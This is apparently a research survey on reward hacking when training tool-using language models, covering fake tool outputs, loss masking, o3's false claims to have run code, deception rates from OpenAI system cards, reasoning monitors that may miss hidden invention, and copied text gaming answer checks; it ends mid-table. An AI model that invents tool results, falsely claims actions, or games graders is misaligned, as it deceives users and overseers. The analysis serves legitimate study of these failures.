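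Li and colleagues used no execution reward or penalty in their main experiments. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the same choice in *ReTool* and say they left out executability to reduce reward hacking. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes only an outcome reward for ZeroTIR, its method for training models to use Python without example transcripts. Bai and colleagues also rewarded only the answer.

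| Project | Starting model | Use of code after training |
|---|---|---|
| ToRL, main experiments | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Share of responses with code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps |
| ReTool | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, after imitating examples | Nearly 98% of responses, with scripts almost five times as long as before |
| ZeroTIR | Qwen2.5 base, 7B | 89% of responses |
| Code-integrated reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Nearly 100% of responses |

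These models needed no bonus because code helped them answer correctly. ReTool scored 67.0% on AIME 2024, while a model trained to reason only in text scored 40.0%. An empty script would not have increased the reward in any of these projects.

An answer-only reward had the opposite effect in DeepEyesV2's preliminary experiment, where the model stopped writing code. Its early scripts were often buggy, and it may have been able to answer many of the questions from the image alone. Leaving execution out of the reward therefore seems to work best when the model can already write reasonable code and the problems require calculation. This conclusion comes from comparing different projects, since none of them tested an execution bonus on the mathematics problems.

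The amount of code a model writes is a poor measure of whether the code is useful. ReTool's scripts grew longer, the opposite of what Li and colleagues feared their penalty would cause, but a long script can also be pointless. Feng and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label the purpose of each script, and the most common purposes were calculation and verification. In ZeroTIR, over 90% of correct responses with code ran only one script. The model in DeepEyesV2 also settled on one script per question, but its scripts were mostly comments.

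The preprint by Bai and colleagues shows most clearly what an execution reward would have reinforced. They sampled 16 responses to each of 60 AIME problems and checked whether the code ran. Their percentages convert to approximately these counts.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All code ran | 209 | 221 |
| At least one script failed | 136 | 394 |

When all the code ran, 49% of responses were right, compared with 26% when at least one script failed. A bonus for error-free code would still have gone to more wrong responses than right ones, and a penalty like ToRL's would have applied to 136 right answers. Some of the difference probably comes from problem difficulty. Wrong responses contained 2.11 scripts on average and right ones 1.47, so the wrong ones had more chances to fail.

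Bai and colleagues argue that failing code can help because the error message prompts the model to revise its work. Their figures support this for only about 5% of the right responses, in which an earlier script failed and the last one ran. In another 34.5%, the last script failed, so the model must have reached the answer through an earlier script or its own reasoning.

Bai and colleagues also warn that a high limit on calls may lead a model to write redundant code to fill its quota. In their example, the model finds all the counts it needs for the problem about 3 and 5, then counts the multiples of 75 and answers with that number, 13. They recommend raising the limit gradually during training, from two calls to four. Such redundant code would be a bad habit rather than a reward shortcut, because it earns nothing when the reward depends only on the answer.

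### Whether code is harder to fake than search

Ma and colleagues left code tools out of their study of tool-call hacking because they considered the effects of code directly observable, but they did not test this claim.

An interpreter shows whether code ran and what it printed, but not whether the model needed the result. In the CodeDance log, the comment-only script came after the answer and could not have contributed to it. ReTool's scripts often checked a result instead of producing one, so their output might matter only when it disagreed with the text. Execution also does not always expose failures, since all the code ran in 221 wrong responses. Checking against an answer key catches those errors, but not useless code in a correct response.

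Code is easier to check than search because software can inspect a script before giving credit for it. A simple program can reject a script that contains only comments or prints a single constant, but there is no equally simple way to tell whether a model used a page it retrieved. None of these projects tested such a filter, and a model could probably get around it with slightly less empty code. If the filter rejects comments, the model can write `print(400)`, and if it also rejects constants, the model can write `print(466 - 66)`. That last script performs a real calculation, and recognising it as pointless requires knowing which part of the problem was difficult.

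Altering the tool's output, as in the test for decorative searches, is more reliable. If the counting script's output is changed to 407 and the model still answers 400 without mentioning the conflict, the model probably did not use the script to reach its answer.

A cruder test is to take away the interpreter. When Bai and colleagues made their trained model reason only in text, its performance dropped significantly on all four problem sets they tried. The model therefore depended on code for many of its answers, but this test can't show which scripts were useful.

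## Inventing tool outputs

A model can run a script that computes nothing, or it can skip the tool and write the tool's output itself. If the scoring program can't distinguish tool output from text the model wrote, an invented result can earn as much reward as a real one.

There is little evidence that a reward has taught a model to invent tool outputs, though it is easy to see how one could. None of the main studies compares how often models invent results when the reward favors doing so and when it doesn't. The evidence comes from a training run that collapsed, controlled tests in which models called tools that didn't exist, and OpenAI's comparisons between its own models.

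### Three kinds of invention

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as what time it was in Park Forest Village, without giving them a clock or any other tool. The right response is for the model to say that it lacks the tool it needs to answer. A model could instead write a complete tool exchange, including a result of 14:05 that no software returned. It could reply that it has checked and the time is 14:05, although the transcript contains no check. Or it could call a function named `get_current_time` that nobody gave it.

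| Behaviour | When it can raise the reward | What would show that training taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake result inside the rollout | The scoring program credits result text without checking where it came from | Fakes increase during training, but not in a second run that credits only real results |
| False claim in the answer | A judge believes the claim and gives a higher score | Claims increase, but not in a second run whose judge sees the log of real calls |
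| Call to a tool that doesn't exist | A bonus counts any well-formed call | Such calls increase, but not in a second run that pays only for calls the software can execute |

A single response can combine all three, but they need different explanations because a given reward may reinforce one and not the others. An exact-match reward depends only on the answer, so claiming to have used a tool doesn't increase it. The claim can increase the reward when a person or a language model grades the whole reply. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also involved a false claim, but the model did make a real call. Calling a tool that doesn't exist usually returns an error and wastes a turn, so it is more likely to be a mistake than a shortcut.

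### How a fake result gets paid

A model first has to learn to write tool outputs. Rollouts contain the text that tools return, and if the training loss covers that text, each successful rollout makes the model more likely to generate it. Training on example transcripts can have the same effect if the loss includes the tool outputs. Many models can probably imitate an interpreter to some extent even without this training, because their pretraining text contains so much program output.

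The second step is that the model gets a chance to write the result itself. In the Search-R1 transcripts, the software stops generation as soon as the model closes its query, then inserts the real passages. If generation doesn't stop there, the model writes the text most likely to follow a call, which is a result, and reasons from it as if the tool had returned it. Even when generation stops at the end of each call, the model can still invent a result, because starting one without making a call never triggers the stop.

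The third step is the reward. *Tool-Star* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to combine several tools, and added 0.1 to the reward for a right answer if the transcript was well formed and contained both a search and a Python call. The rule detects calls by the markers around them. In *Tool-Star*, software ran the calls, so the markers normally meant that the model had used both tools. If another project applied the same rule but let the model keep generating after each call, a right answer with invented search and Python results would earn the same 0.1.

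Inventing a result doesn't always earn more reward than using the tool. If real searches make the model more accurate, the reward for a right answer favours searching. Inventing a result earns more when the reward also scores something the model can make up more easily than it can find.

Suppose half the reward is for a right answer and the other half is for a judge's rating of how well the tool results support the answer. With real searches, the model is right 60% of the time and the results support its answer 60% of the time, so it earns 0.60 on average. If it invents the results, it is right only 45% of the time, but the results always support its answer, so it earns 0.725. The identifiers in Proof-of-Use block the simplest version of inventing results, because the citation check accepts only items that a tool returned.

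A model that invents a tool's output can also leave out any error message. Under ToRL's penalty of 0.5 for failed code, a script that fails 40% of the time lowers the reward by 0.2 on average. An invented output avoids this penalty unless the scorer checks what the interpreter did.

### What loss masking leaves out

Leaving out some details of GRPO, such as its limit on how far one update can move the model, the masked loss for one rollout is

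L = −(A / M) · Σ mₜ log pₜ

Here A is the rollout's advantage, and pₜ is the probability the model assigns to token t given the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the software inserted it, and M is the number of tokens the model wrote. Without masking, every mₜ is 1.

With the mask, the model isn't trained to predict the tool's output, but the output stays in the model's context. The probabilities of later tokens still depend on it, so training can still teach the model to use it.

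Suppose the model calculates 17 × 24 in Python and the rollout gets an advantage of 1. The model gives every possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. When a token appears in the rollout, training pushes up its raw score by an amount proportional to A(1 − p), where A is the advantage and p is the token's probability. The tokens the model found least likely therefore get the largest push. In the table, each item counts as one token, the probabilities are made up, and the push is shown before dividing by the number of tokens.

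| Token | Came from | Model's probability | Push without mask | Push with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | Model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| `(17*24)` | Model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Marker that closes the code | Model | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Marker that opens the result | Software | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| `408` | Software | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Marker that closes the result | Software | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
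| `408` in the answer | Model | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the mask, 1.60 of the total push of 1.90 goes to tokens that the software inserted, so most of the update trains the model to open a result after its own code and fill in a number. The number is correct in this example, but the model may pick up the habit without being able to do the arithmetic on the next problem.

Real tool outputs are usually much longer than three tokens. Dong and colleagues retrieved ten web pages for each search during training, so the text from tools could easily be longer than what the model wrote.

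Failed rollouts cause a different problem. If a search returns a good page and the model then answers wrongly, the advantage is negative, and an unmasked loss makes the page's text and the markers around it less likely. The model didn't generate any of that text, so these updates don't teach it when to search, and they may damage its ability to write properly formatted transcripts.

Masking does not always prevent training from reinforcing fake tool results. If the model writes a fake result, the mask is 1 for those tokens because the model generated them, so a rewarded rollout makes the fake more likely. Some software might instead identify tool outputs by their result markers and so mask the fake too, but it would still reinforce the answer that the model based on the fake result.

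Masking therefore doesn't prevent the model from inventing results unless the software also stops generation at every call. A designer can go further and block the model from writing result markers, or have the scorer ignore any result that the software didn't insert. These precautions are simple because the software already has a record of what it inserted. Dong and colleagues tested only the mask.

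### Tool-Star's collapse without masking

Dong and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate about 54,000 examples. They then used GRPO on about 10,000 harder questions, with eight rollouts per question and at most three tool calls per rollout. A badly formatted transcript scored −1, a well-formed one with a wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored 1, or 1.1 if the model had used both tools.

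The paper's standard method masks all tool outputs. Without the mask, the reward quickly fell to −1 and the model showed what the paper calls persistent "strategy hacking". This controlled comparison shows that the method needed masking to work.

It is much weaker evidence that the model learned to invent results for reward. A reward shortcut raises the reward, and −1 is the lowest possible score. Bad formatting also scores −1, so the fall in reward to −1 shows that the model's transcripts had become malformed. Dong and colleagues don't describe the model inventing tool outputs.

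The model may have broken the required format by starting to write its own tool results. Or training on web pages and program output may have damaged its writing more generally. Reading the transcripts from just before the collapse would help tell these apart. If invented results were the cause, they should appear while the reward is still above −1.

The reward probably never recovered because GRPO provides no learning signal from a question when all eight rollouts score −1. Many training recipes include a penalty that pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself, but Dong and colleagues had set this penalty to zero.

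They contrast the collapse with *Agent Models* (Zhang et al., 2025), in which they report that a model with a single tool didn't learn to hack the reward this way. They suggest that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

This could be right, since a model that reads both web pages and interpreter output would be trained to predict two very different kinds of text. But the two projects differ in more than the number of tools, and Dong and colleagues didn't train a single-tool version of their model without the mask. Jin and colleagues found that masking made their model, which had only a search engine, more accurate. Masking therefore seems worth using with one tool too, even if training doesn't collapse without it.

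### Inventing tools after training on maths

Yin and colleagues tested whether reasoning training makes models invent tools. They chose 296 tools and had ChatGPT-4o write questions that a model could answer only by calling them. The model had no tools in one test and an irrelevant tool in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A second language model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

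Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained in two versions with ReCall, a GRPO recipe for tool use. In the standard version, the model had to write out its reasoning before acting. The other version left out the reasoning but used the same data, reward and settings. The table gives the share of responses with an invented or misused tool, and the reward on validation tasks where the right tools were available.

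| Model | No tools | Irrelevant tool only | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Both versions had the same reward function, so that alone can't explain the gap between 41.4% and 90.2%. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step. But the model with reasoning also learned more. Its validation reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the model without it. The reasoning model may invent more tools simply because training changed it more. Comparing the two models at points in training where they had reached the same reward would help separate these explanations. This should be possible, because Yin and colleagues saved a copy of the standard model every 100 steps.

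A general loss of ability to follow instructions also doesn't explain why the model became much more likely to invent tools. After training, its score on IFEval, a test of basic instructions, fell from 62.4 to 59.8, while its score on a separate test of tool calling over several turns rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on the GSM8K maths problems without tools. As its maths improved, it became more likely to invent or misuse tools in both tests. They plot these results as curves but don't give the final numbers in the text.

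That run had no tool outputs in the loss and no tool calls to reward, so neither unmasked tool outputs nor a bonus for tool calls could have caused the increase. Yin and colleagues suggest that rewarding confident step-by-step reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content, and that this habit carries over to tool use.

A broader explanation based on rewards is still possible. Every GSM8K problem has an answer, so a model trained on them is never rewarded for saying it can't answer. For the same reason, training made EchoSpec's search agents less likely to decline. A model that has learned to always answer may make up a clock reading when someone asks for the time.

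A designer could test this by adding maths problems with missing information and rewarding the model for pointing out that it is missing. If the model still invented tool outputs more often, there would be a much stronger case that reasoning itself is the cause.

Yin and colleagues also compared models with and without reasoning after training had finished. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, so the same model can be tested both ways.

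| Model | No tools, thinking off | No tools, thinking on | Irrelevant tool, thinking off | Irrelevant tool, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

All the rates rise, but by very different amounts. If each test had one question per tool, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is four responses out of 296, which could be chance. The rise from 36.2% to 56.8% is about 61 responses. Writing out reasoning can therefore make a model misuse tools more often with no change to the model. This doesn't entirely rule out the reward as a cause, because earlier training shaped how the model behaves in each mode.

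The difference was larger for a Qwen model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. When no tools were available, it invented them in 74.3% of responses, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. However, DeepSeek built the reasoning model from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so some of the difference may have existed before it learned to reason.

These inventions seem to be a side effect that appears when a model trained on answerable questions gets one it can't answer. They don't meet the definition of a reward shortcut, because nothing shows that calling a missing tool ever earned a reward in training.

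### The laptop that o3 claimed to have

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. In over 1,000 test conversations, it found 71 in which the model claimed to have run code on its own laptop. The model had no laptop, and no tool for running code in those conversations. The testers were looking for false statements, so the 71 cases can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They are also weak evidence about current models, because they come from an old pre-release one.

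Invented tool outputs are false claims in the answer, and it is harder to see how a reward could have taught them. Transluce suggested that rewarding only correct outcomes may encourage a model to guess, and that pretending to run code may improve its accuracy on some training tasks. A model that writes out each line's output can sometimes trace a short program correctly. Transluce also pointed out that o3 had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asked how it had got a number, it had to reconstruct what it had done, and might invent an explanation.

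The last explanation could hold even if training never rewarded lying. But Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models more often claimed to use code tools than its GPT models did, which suggests that something about how OpenAI trained or ran the reasoning models contributed.

Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* ties the behavior more directly to reward, suggesting that the model may have been rewarded for successful tool calls and that some fake calls got into the training data. This would be the third step of the mechanism above, but it is speculation by an outside commentator. In a blog post about o3-mini, Halstead and Westover report that the model sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it couldn't do, and that its reasoning often showed that it meant to deceive. They argue that the cause might instead be deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written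 policies before they answer, though they also propose experiments to test other explanations.

A simpler explanation is also possible. People often write that they ran something on a laptop or spent the afternoon on a document, and a model trained on their writing may repeat such phrases when asked to explain its work. Some of these claims, such as having needed a weekend to read a file, would do little to impress a grader, but a claim to have tested some code could well lead to a higher score.

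To find out which explanation is right, someone would need to count these claims before and after reinforcement learning, and repeat the training with a judge that can see which tools the model used. Only OpenAI could have done this for o3. In the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, and explains that models can learn during reinforcement learning to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. It doesn't identify the reward that taught o3 to make these claims.

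### Paying a model to admit that a tool failed

If a tool breaks and the grader checks only the answer, a model that admits the failure earns nothing. One that invents a result and guesses is right with some probability g, so it earns g on average. A reward of a for admitting the failure reverses the incentive if

a > g

When the search tool fails on a yes-or-no question, the model still has about a 50% chance of guessing right, so the reward for admitting the failure would have to exceed 0.5 to make admitting it better than guessing.

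Rewarding every admission of tool failure, however, would create a new shortcut. If admissions always received a reward of 0.6, a model with less than a 60% chance of answering correctly would gain by claiming that a working tool had failed. The training software therefore needs a record of whether the tool worked, and the easiest way to get one is to break the tool on purpose.

To train GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled tools such as the browser or made them return error codes. In others, it removed an image that the question referred to, or set a programming task that needed network access the model didn't have. OpenAI chose these settings because earlier reasoning models had been particularly deceptive in them.

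The table compares GPT-5's reasoning version with o3. The first three rows give the share of deceptive responses, so lower is better. The last row gives the share of unanswerable questions the model properly declined to answer, so higher is better.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
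| Declining unanswerable questions (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

These are large improvements, and they fit the explanation that o3 invented results because training had never rewarded admitting failure. But they aren't a clean test of that explanation, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The largest gains are on tests that closely resemble the new training tasks. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark that includes questions with false premises or missing details, GPT-5 improved by only nine points. It may have learned to report a broken tool or a missing image without becoming much better at recognising other questions it can't answer.

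OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' reasoning for deception in conversations representative of ordinary use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and about 2.1% of GPT-5's. In an internal check, 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of all deceptive responses. The 4.8% and 2.1% rates cover many kinds of deception, some of them minor, so they don't measure how often either model invented a tool output.

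Later models seem to have kept most of the improvement in handling broken browsers. In the similar test described earlier, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each responded deceptively about 9% of the time, close to GPT-5's 11%. The tests may not be identical, but the results suggest that progress slowed after the first large drop.

If the model invents a result in every attempt at an impossible task, GRPO has no honest attempt to reinforce. A reward for admitting failure therefore works best on a model that still does so some of the time, so it may be better to introduce it before other training removes that behavior. OpenAI doesn't describe the algorithm it used or how large the reward was.

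Yin and colleagues are less hopeful about reducing tool invention. Telling the model not to invent tools barely helped. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, reduced invention substantially but made the model much less useful. They conclude that this trade-off is unavoidable, but two remedies are thin evidence for such a strong claim. Neither remedy involved making some training tasks impossible and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. OpenAI's figures suggest that a model can become more capable and more willing to admit failure at the same time. However, OpenAI hasn't shown whether the change made the model worse in other ways, so a smaller trade-off could still exist.

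OpenAI reports broader measures for more recent models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in typical ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.5 had higher rates of some kinds of misbehaviour than GPT-5.4 and lower rates of others. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused some false alarms.

In a separate check on internal coding work, GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own. As with o3's claims, the model presents itself as having done something it didn't do, but it doesn't necessarily invent a tool output. OpenAI judged nearly all the misbehaviour in that check to be low in severity.

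OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That measure covers much more than false claims about tools. Astra is also less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning, so a monitor that relies on the reasoning could miss more of the tool outputs Astra still invents.

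## Copying retrieved text into the answer

A model can run a search, find a useful page, and then copy the page's text into its response instead of working out the answer. This is a shortcut if the task required the model to select information or reason about it, the scoring program rewards an answer for containing the right words, and training made the copying more common.

Copying words from a page is often appropriate. The model copied the answer "McComb, Mississippi" from a search result, but it selected only the two words that mattered. Similarly, a writer who quotes properly picks a passage because its wording matters, marks it as someone else's, and connects it to a claim.

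There is little evidence that models learn to copy retrieved text. One team saw its model write very long answers but published no figures, and another mentions copying only as an example of behavior its scoring rules can detect. In the best-measured case, the model copied the user's query rather than a retrieved page.

### One right word in fifty

Suppose a question asks for the town where Britney Spears was born, and the answer key is "McComb". The model pastes in a 50-word passage that mentions McComb once. A containment rule, which checks only whether the key appears somewhere in the answer, gives this a score of 1. Exact match gives it 0. Token F1 falls between them, because it counts shared words but marks an answer down for extra ones:

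F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the key)

Here that is 2 × 1 / (50 + 1), or about 0.04.

*Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind Pangu DeepDiver) includes a question on which a containment check makes a worse error. The question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. Wilhelm Wundt founded the field, so the key is his father, Maximilian Wundt. But Wilhelm's full name was Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt, and the first page in the search results gives it. An answer that copies this full name contains the key, so the check would accept it even though it names the son.

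| Answer | Containment | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximilian Wundt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| His father was Maximilian Wundt | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Wilhelm Wundt | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A 50-word passage about Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |

When a question asks for the name of someone's father, a model can respond by pasting in a retrieved passage. Containment scoring checks only whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the response, so the passage gets full marks if it contains the father's name, even if the name there refers to someone else. F1 scoring measures word overlap with the reference answer and penalizes extra words, so a long passage gets almost no credit. However, F1 gives half marks to the wrong man if he shares the father's surname and both names are two words long.

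F1 also rewards a model for listing its guesses. If k one-word answers are equally likely, choosing one scores 1/k on average, while listing all of them scores 2/(k + 1), which is higher when k is at least 2. With two candidates, the model scores 0.67 by listing both and an average of 0.50 by choosing one.

An F1 reward can reinforce copying retrieved text into the answer even when the copied answer scores only 0.04, because GRPO can magnify that score when every other attempt scores 0. Exact match avoids this because the copied answer also scores 0.

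### Long answers in ZeroSearch

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to search without paying for a search engine by having a second language model write the pages a search might return. In preliminary experiments with an exact-match reward, the model wrote excessively long answers, which they interpret as a way to increase the chance of including the right one. They switched to F1 for the main experiments.

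The long answers are puzzling because a strict exact-match reward would give them no credit. Sun and colleagues use strict exact match to evaluate their models, so the reward in the preliminary experiments was presumably more lenient, perhaps checking only whether the response contained the correct answer. They don't report answer lengths or compare runs that differ only in the reward. The long answers may also have been lists of guesses from memory rather than text copied from a page. The report therefore supports the idea that lenient scoring encourages padding, but it provides little evidence about copying.

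After the switch to an F1 reward, the best seven-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% under strict exact match on seven benchmarks, so it gave a short, correct answer to at least that share of questions. Search-R1 averaged 39.5%, but it was retrained with the same reward, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much the change of reward helped.

A strict reward can also train a good search agent. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding et al., 2026) compared a plain exact-match reward with three methods that also assign credit to individual steps. The plain reward gave the highest average accuracy in three of five settings, including 49.5% with Qwen3-8B. Zhao and colleagues didn't test an F1 reward. They also measured accuracy by exact match, so their results don't show how often a model gave a correct answer in wording the answer key didn't accept.

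### Notes that contain the answer

Shi and colleagues' method, AutoRefine, applies a containment check to the model's notes. After each search, which returns three documents, the model writes a summary between two markers before it continues. The reward has three levels:

R = F1 of the final answer, if that is above 0

R = 0.1, if the F1 is 0 but the notes contain every word of the key

R = 0 otherwise

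The check pools all the notes from an attempt and tests only whether the words appear. It doesn't account for length or copying, so a pasted document gets the same 0.1 as one well-chosen sentence. Pasting is also safer, because a model that selects passages may leave out a required word. The page about Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt would pass the check too.

AutoRefine trains with GRPO, so when all five attempts at a question are wrong, this small bonus can determine the whole update.

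The formula also rewards copying into the notes more than copying into the final answer. Pasting the 50-word passage about McComb into the answer earns 0.04, and because that score is above 0, the bonus of 0.1 no longer applies. Pasting the same passage into the notes and then giving a completely wrong answer earns 0.1.

Shi and colleagues do not report that their model did any of this, and their measurements suggest that it didn't copy whole documents. The notes averaged about 100 to 200 tokens, compared with at least 600 for the documents. Late in training, the notes contained the answer almost as often as the documents did, so the model was leaving out most of the text but usually keeping the answer. Average lengths can't rule out that it copied the best sentence or two, but selecting those sentences was much of the purpose of the notes.

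Several features of the training may have discouraged pasting. A right answer earned up to ten times as much as the bonus, and shorter notes may have helped the model answer correctly. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, too few for 600 tokens of pasted text after each of the five searches allowed. AutoRefine's version of GRPO also divides each attempt's loss by its length, so in a rewarded attempt, each word of a long note is reinforced less than each word of a short one. Nobody has tested which of these features mattered.

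The bonus seems to have been useful despite its loophole. Shi and colleagues removed the bonus, then removed the notes as well, and measured average exact-match accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Three-billion-parameter model | Full method | Without the bonus | Without the bonus or the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 40.5% | 37.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | 39.6% | 36.0% | 33.3% |

Both versions lost about three points of accuracy without the bonus, so the bonus probably didn't mainly teach the model to paste documents.

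### When copying looks like grounding

A designer who wants answers based on evidence might add a grounding reward equal to the share of the answer's words that also appear in the retrieved passages. An answer copied entirely from a retrieved passage scores 1, even if the passage is irrelevant to the question.

In one ZeroSearch transcript, the model retrieves two pages about the musician Vincent Novello. According to these pages, he was born in London, England, on 6 September 1781 and died on 9 August 1861. A model could copy his birthplace from the pages, but it would have to calculate his age at death, 79, because neither page gives it. The table averages a containment score with an overlap score.

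| Question | Answer | Containment | Overlap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | London, England | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Birthplace | The pasted page | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age at death | 79 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Age at death | The pasted page | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

On both questions, pasting the retrieved page earns as much reward as answering correctly. This happens on the second question even though the page never states his age, because the grounding term gives no reward for a number the model worked out. Replacing containment with exact match fixes the problem on the first question, where the pasted page would then earn only 0.5 for the birthplace, but it doesn't break the tie on the second.

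A reward based on text overlap also favours keeping an author's wording, even when a paraphrase would be clearer. A language model judge can recognise that a paraphrase or a calculation follows from the page. But it will also accept a copied sentence, because the page says exactly the same thing, so copying remains a reliable way to score well on a citation reward.

### Writing new rules during training

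*DR Tulu* describes how scoring rules that change during training can catch this. The project trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write long research reports with citations. No answer key exists for such reports, so a judge scores them against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. It gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total is:

score = sum of (weight × judgement) / sum of the positive weights

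Rubrics can give negative weights to criteria for bad behaviour. Suppose a rubric has two criteria about content, each with a weight of 1. A report made of copied passages satisfies both and scores 1, while a report in the model's own words satisfies one fully and the other partly, and scores 0.75. Adding a criterion for copying with a weight of −1 lowers the copied report's score to 0.5, below the other report's 0.75.

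At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the attempts at a question, including their search results, and writes new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria describe faults. *DR Tulu* gives the example of copying retrieved text word for word to maximise citation precision, the share of citations that properly support their claims. It says negative criteria can identify and suppress this copying, but the main text doesn't report how often the model copied or whether it copied less afterwards.

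The software then discards any new criterion on which every attempt gets the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most. A criterion against copying is therefore discarded if every attempt copies. Discarding it makes no immediate difference, because a deduction shared by every attempt has no effect under GRPO, but it means the method can't discourage copying once the model copies every time. The criterion is also discarded when copying stops, and GPT-4.1 would have to detect the behaviour again if it returned.

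Removing the evolving criteria lowered average performance by up to two points, and the gap grew during training. This controlled comparison measures the total effect of the new criteria. *DR Tulu* attributes the growing gap to new knowledge the model found while searching, so the result isn't evidence that the criteria reduced copying.

The project also limited the citation reward to the first 650 steps of the main run, though copying may not have been the reason. After that, copying could no longer earn this reward, but the rubrics could still reward well-supported claims. Two branches of one run, one with the citation reward and one without, performed similarly.

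*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, calls *DR Tulu*'s negative criteria proactive. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that rubrics which change during training adapt only to behaviour the model has already produced. This description fits *DR Tulu* better, since GPT-4.1 writes the criteria after reading the model's attempts. *RubricArmor*'s own method simulates ways of exploiting a rubric and repairs the rubric before training begins.

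### Copying the query instead of rewriting it

*SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related shortcut at an earlier stage of the search. Its model rewrites a user's query so that a search engine returns better pages. The reward is NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant pages appear near the top of the first ten results.

When Wang and colleagues reproduced earlier methods, they found that models tended to stop rewriting and send the original query unchanged. On HotpotQA, the original queries scored 0.663, while rewrites by the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.637, so the model could increase its reward just by copying. Better rewrites were possible, since GPT-4.1 reached 0.712 without special training, but a small model would have to try many worse ones before finding them. They add that many search engines have been trained on benchmarks such as HotpotQA, so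 even a sensible change of wording can lower the score.

The older prompt encouraged copying too, because it told the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one. Wang and colleagues replaced this with a prompt that encourages exploration. They then added a penalty, p, for copying:

reward = score − p if the new query is identical to the original, and the score alone otherwise

| Version | NDCG@10 | Share of queries changed |
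|---|---|---|
| Older prompt | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| New prompt | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| New prompt and copy penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt eliminated most of the copying. The penalty removed nearly all the remaining copies but didn't improve the search results. No version combined the older prompt with the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty alone would have been enough. The size of the penalty is also unclear, since the paper gives p as 0.02 beside these results and 0.05 in the text.

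Some of the copying under the older prompt was legitimate, because the prompt allowed copying when the original query was good enough. The model still changed half the queries in this test.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty slightly hurts performance by forcing changes to queries that were already ideal. This is plausible, but the difference of 0.002 is probably too small to support it. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the noise. They subtracted a baseline, such as the median score of the attempts at the same query, from every reward. This should change nothing under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway, but the version with the subtraction scored 0.0024 higher than the one without it.

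The penalty has a clearer problem when the original query already works perfectly. If all the attempts get the same search score, they differ only in the penalty, and GRPO scales up that difference, so even a small p pushes the model hard to change the query. The model can also avoid the penalty by changing one unimportant word, and measuring the share of queries changed would not reveal this.

*QREF* (2026) rewards a query-rewriting model for finding more of the needed evidence than the original queries found, so copying those queries should gain nothing. It also heavily penalizes rewrites that return empty or malformed results. Because the reward depends on the search results rather than the wording, no penalty is needed for keeping a good query.

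### Honest answers that the remedies punish

Each way of discouraging copying also lowers the reward for some answers that a user would be happy with.

| Remedy | Copying that can still pay | Honest answer that loses reward |
|---|---|---|
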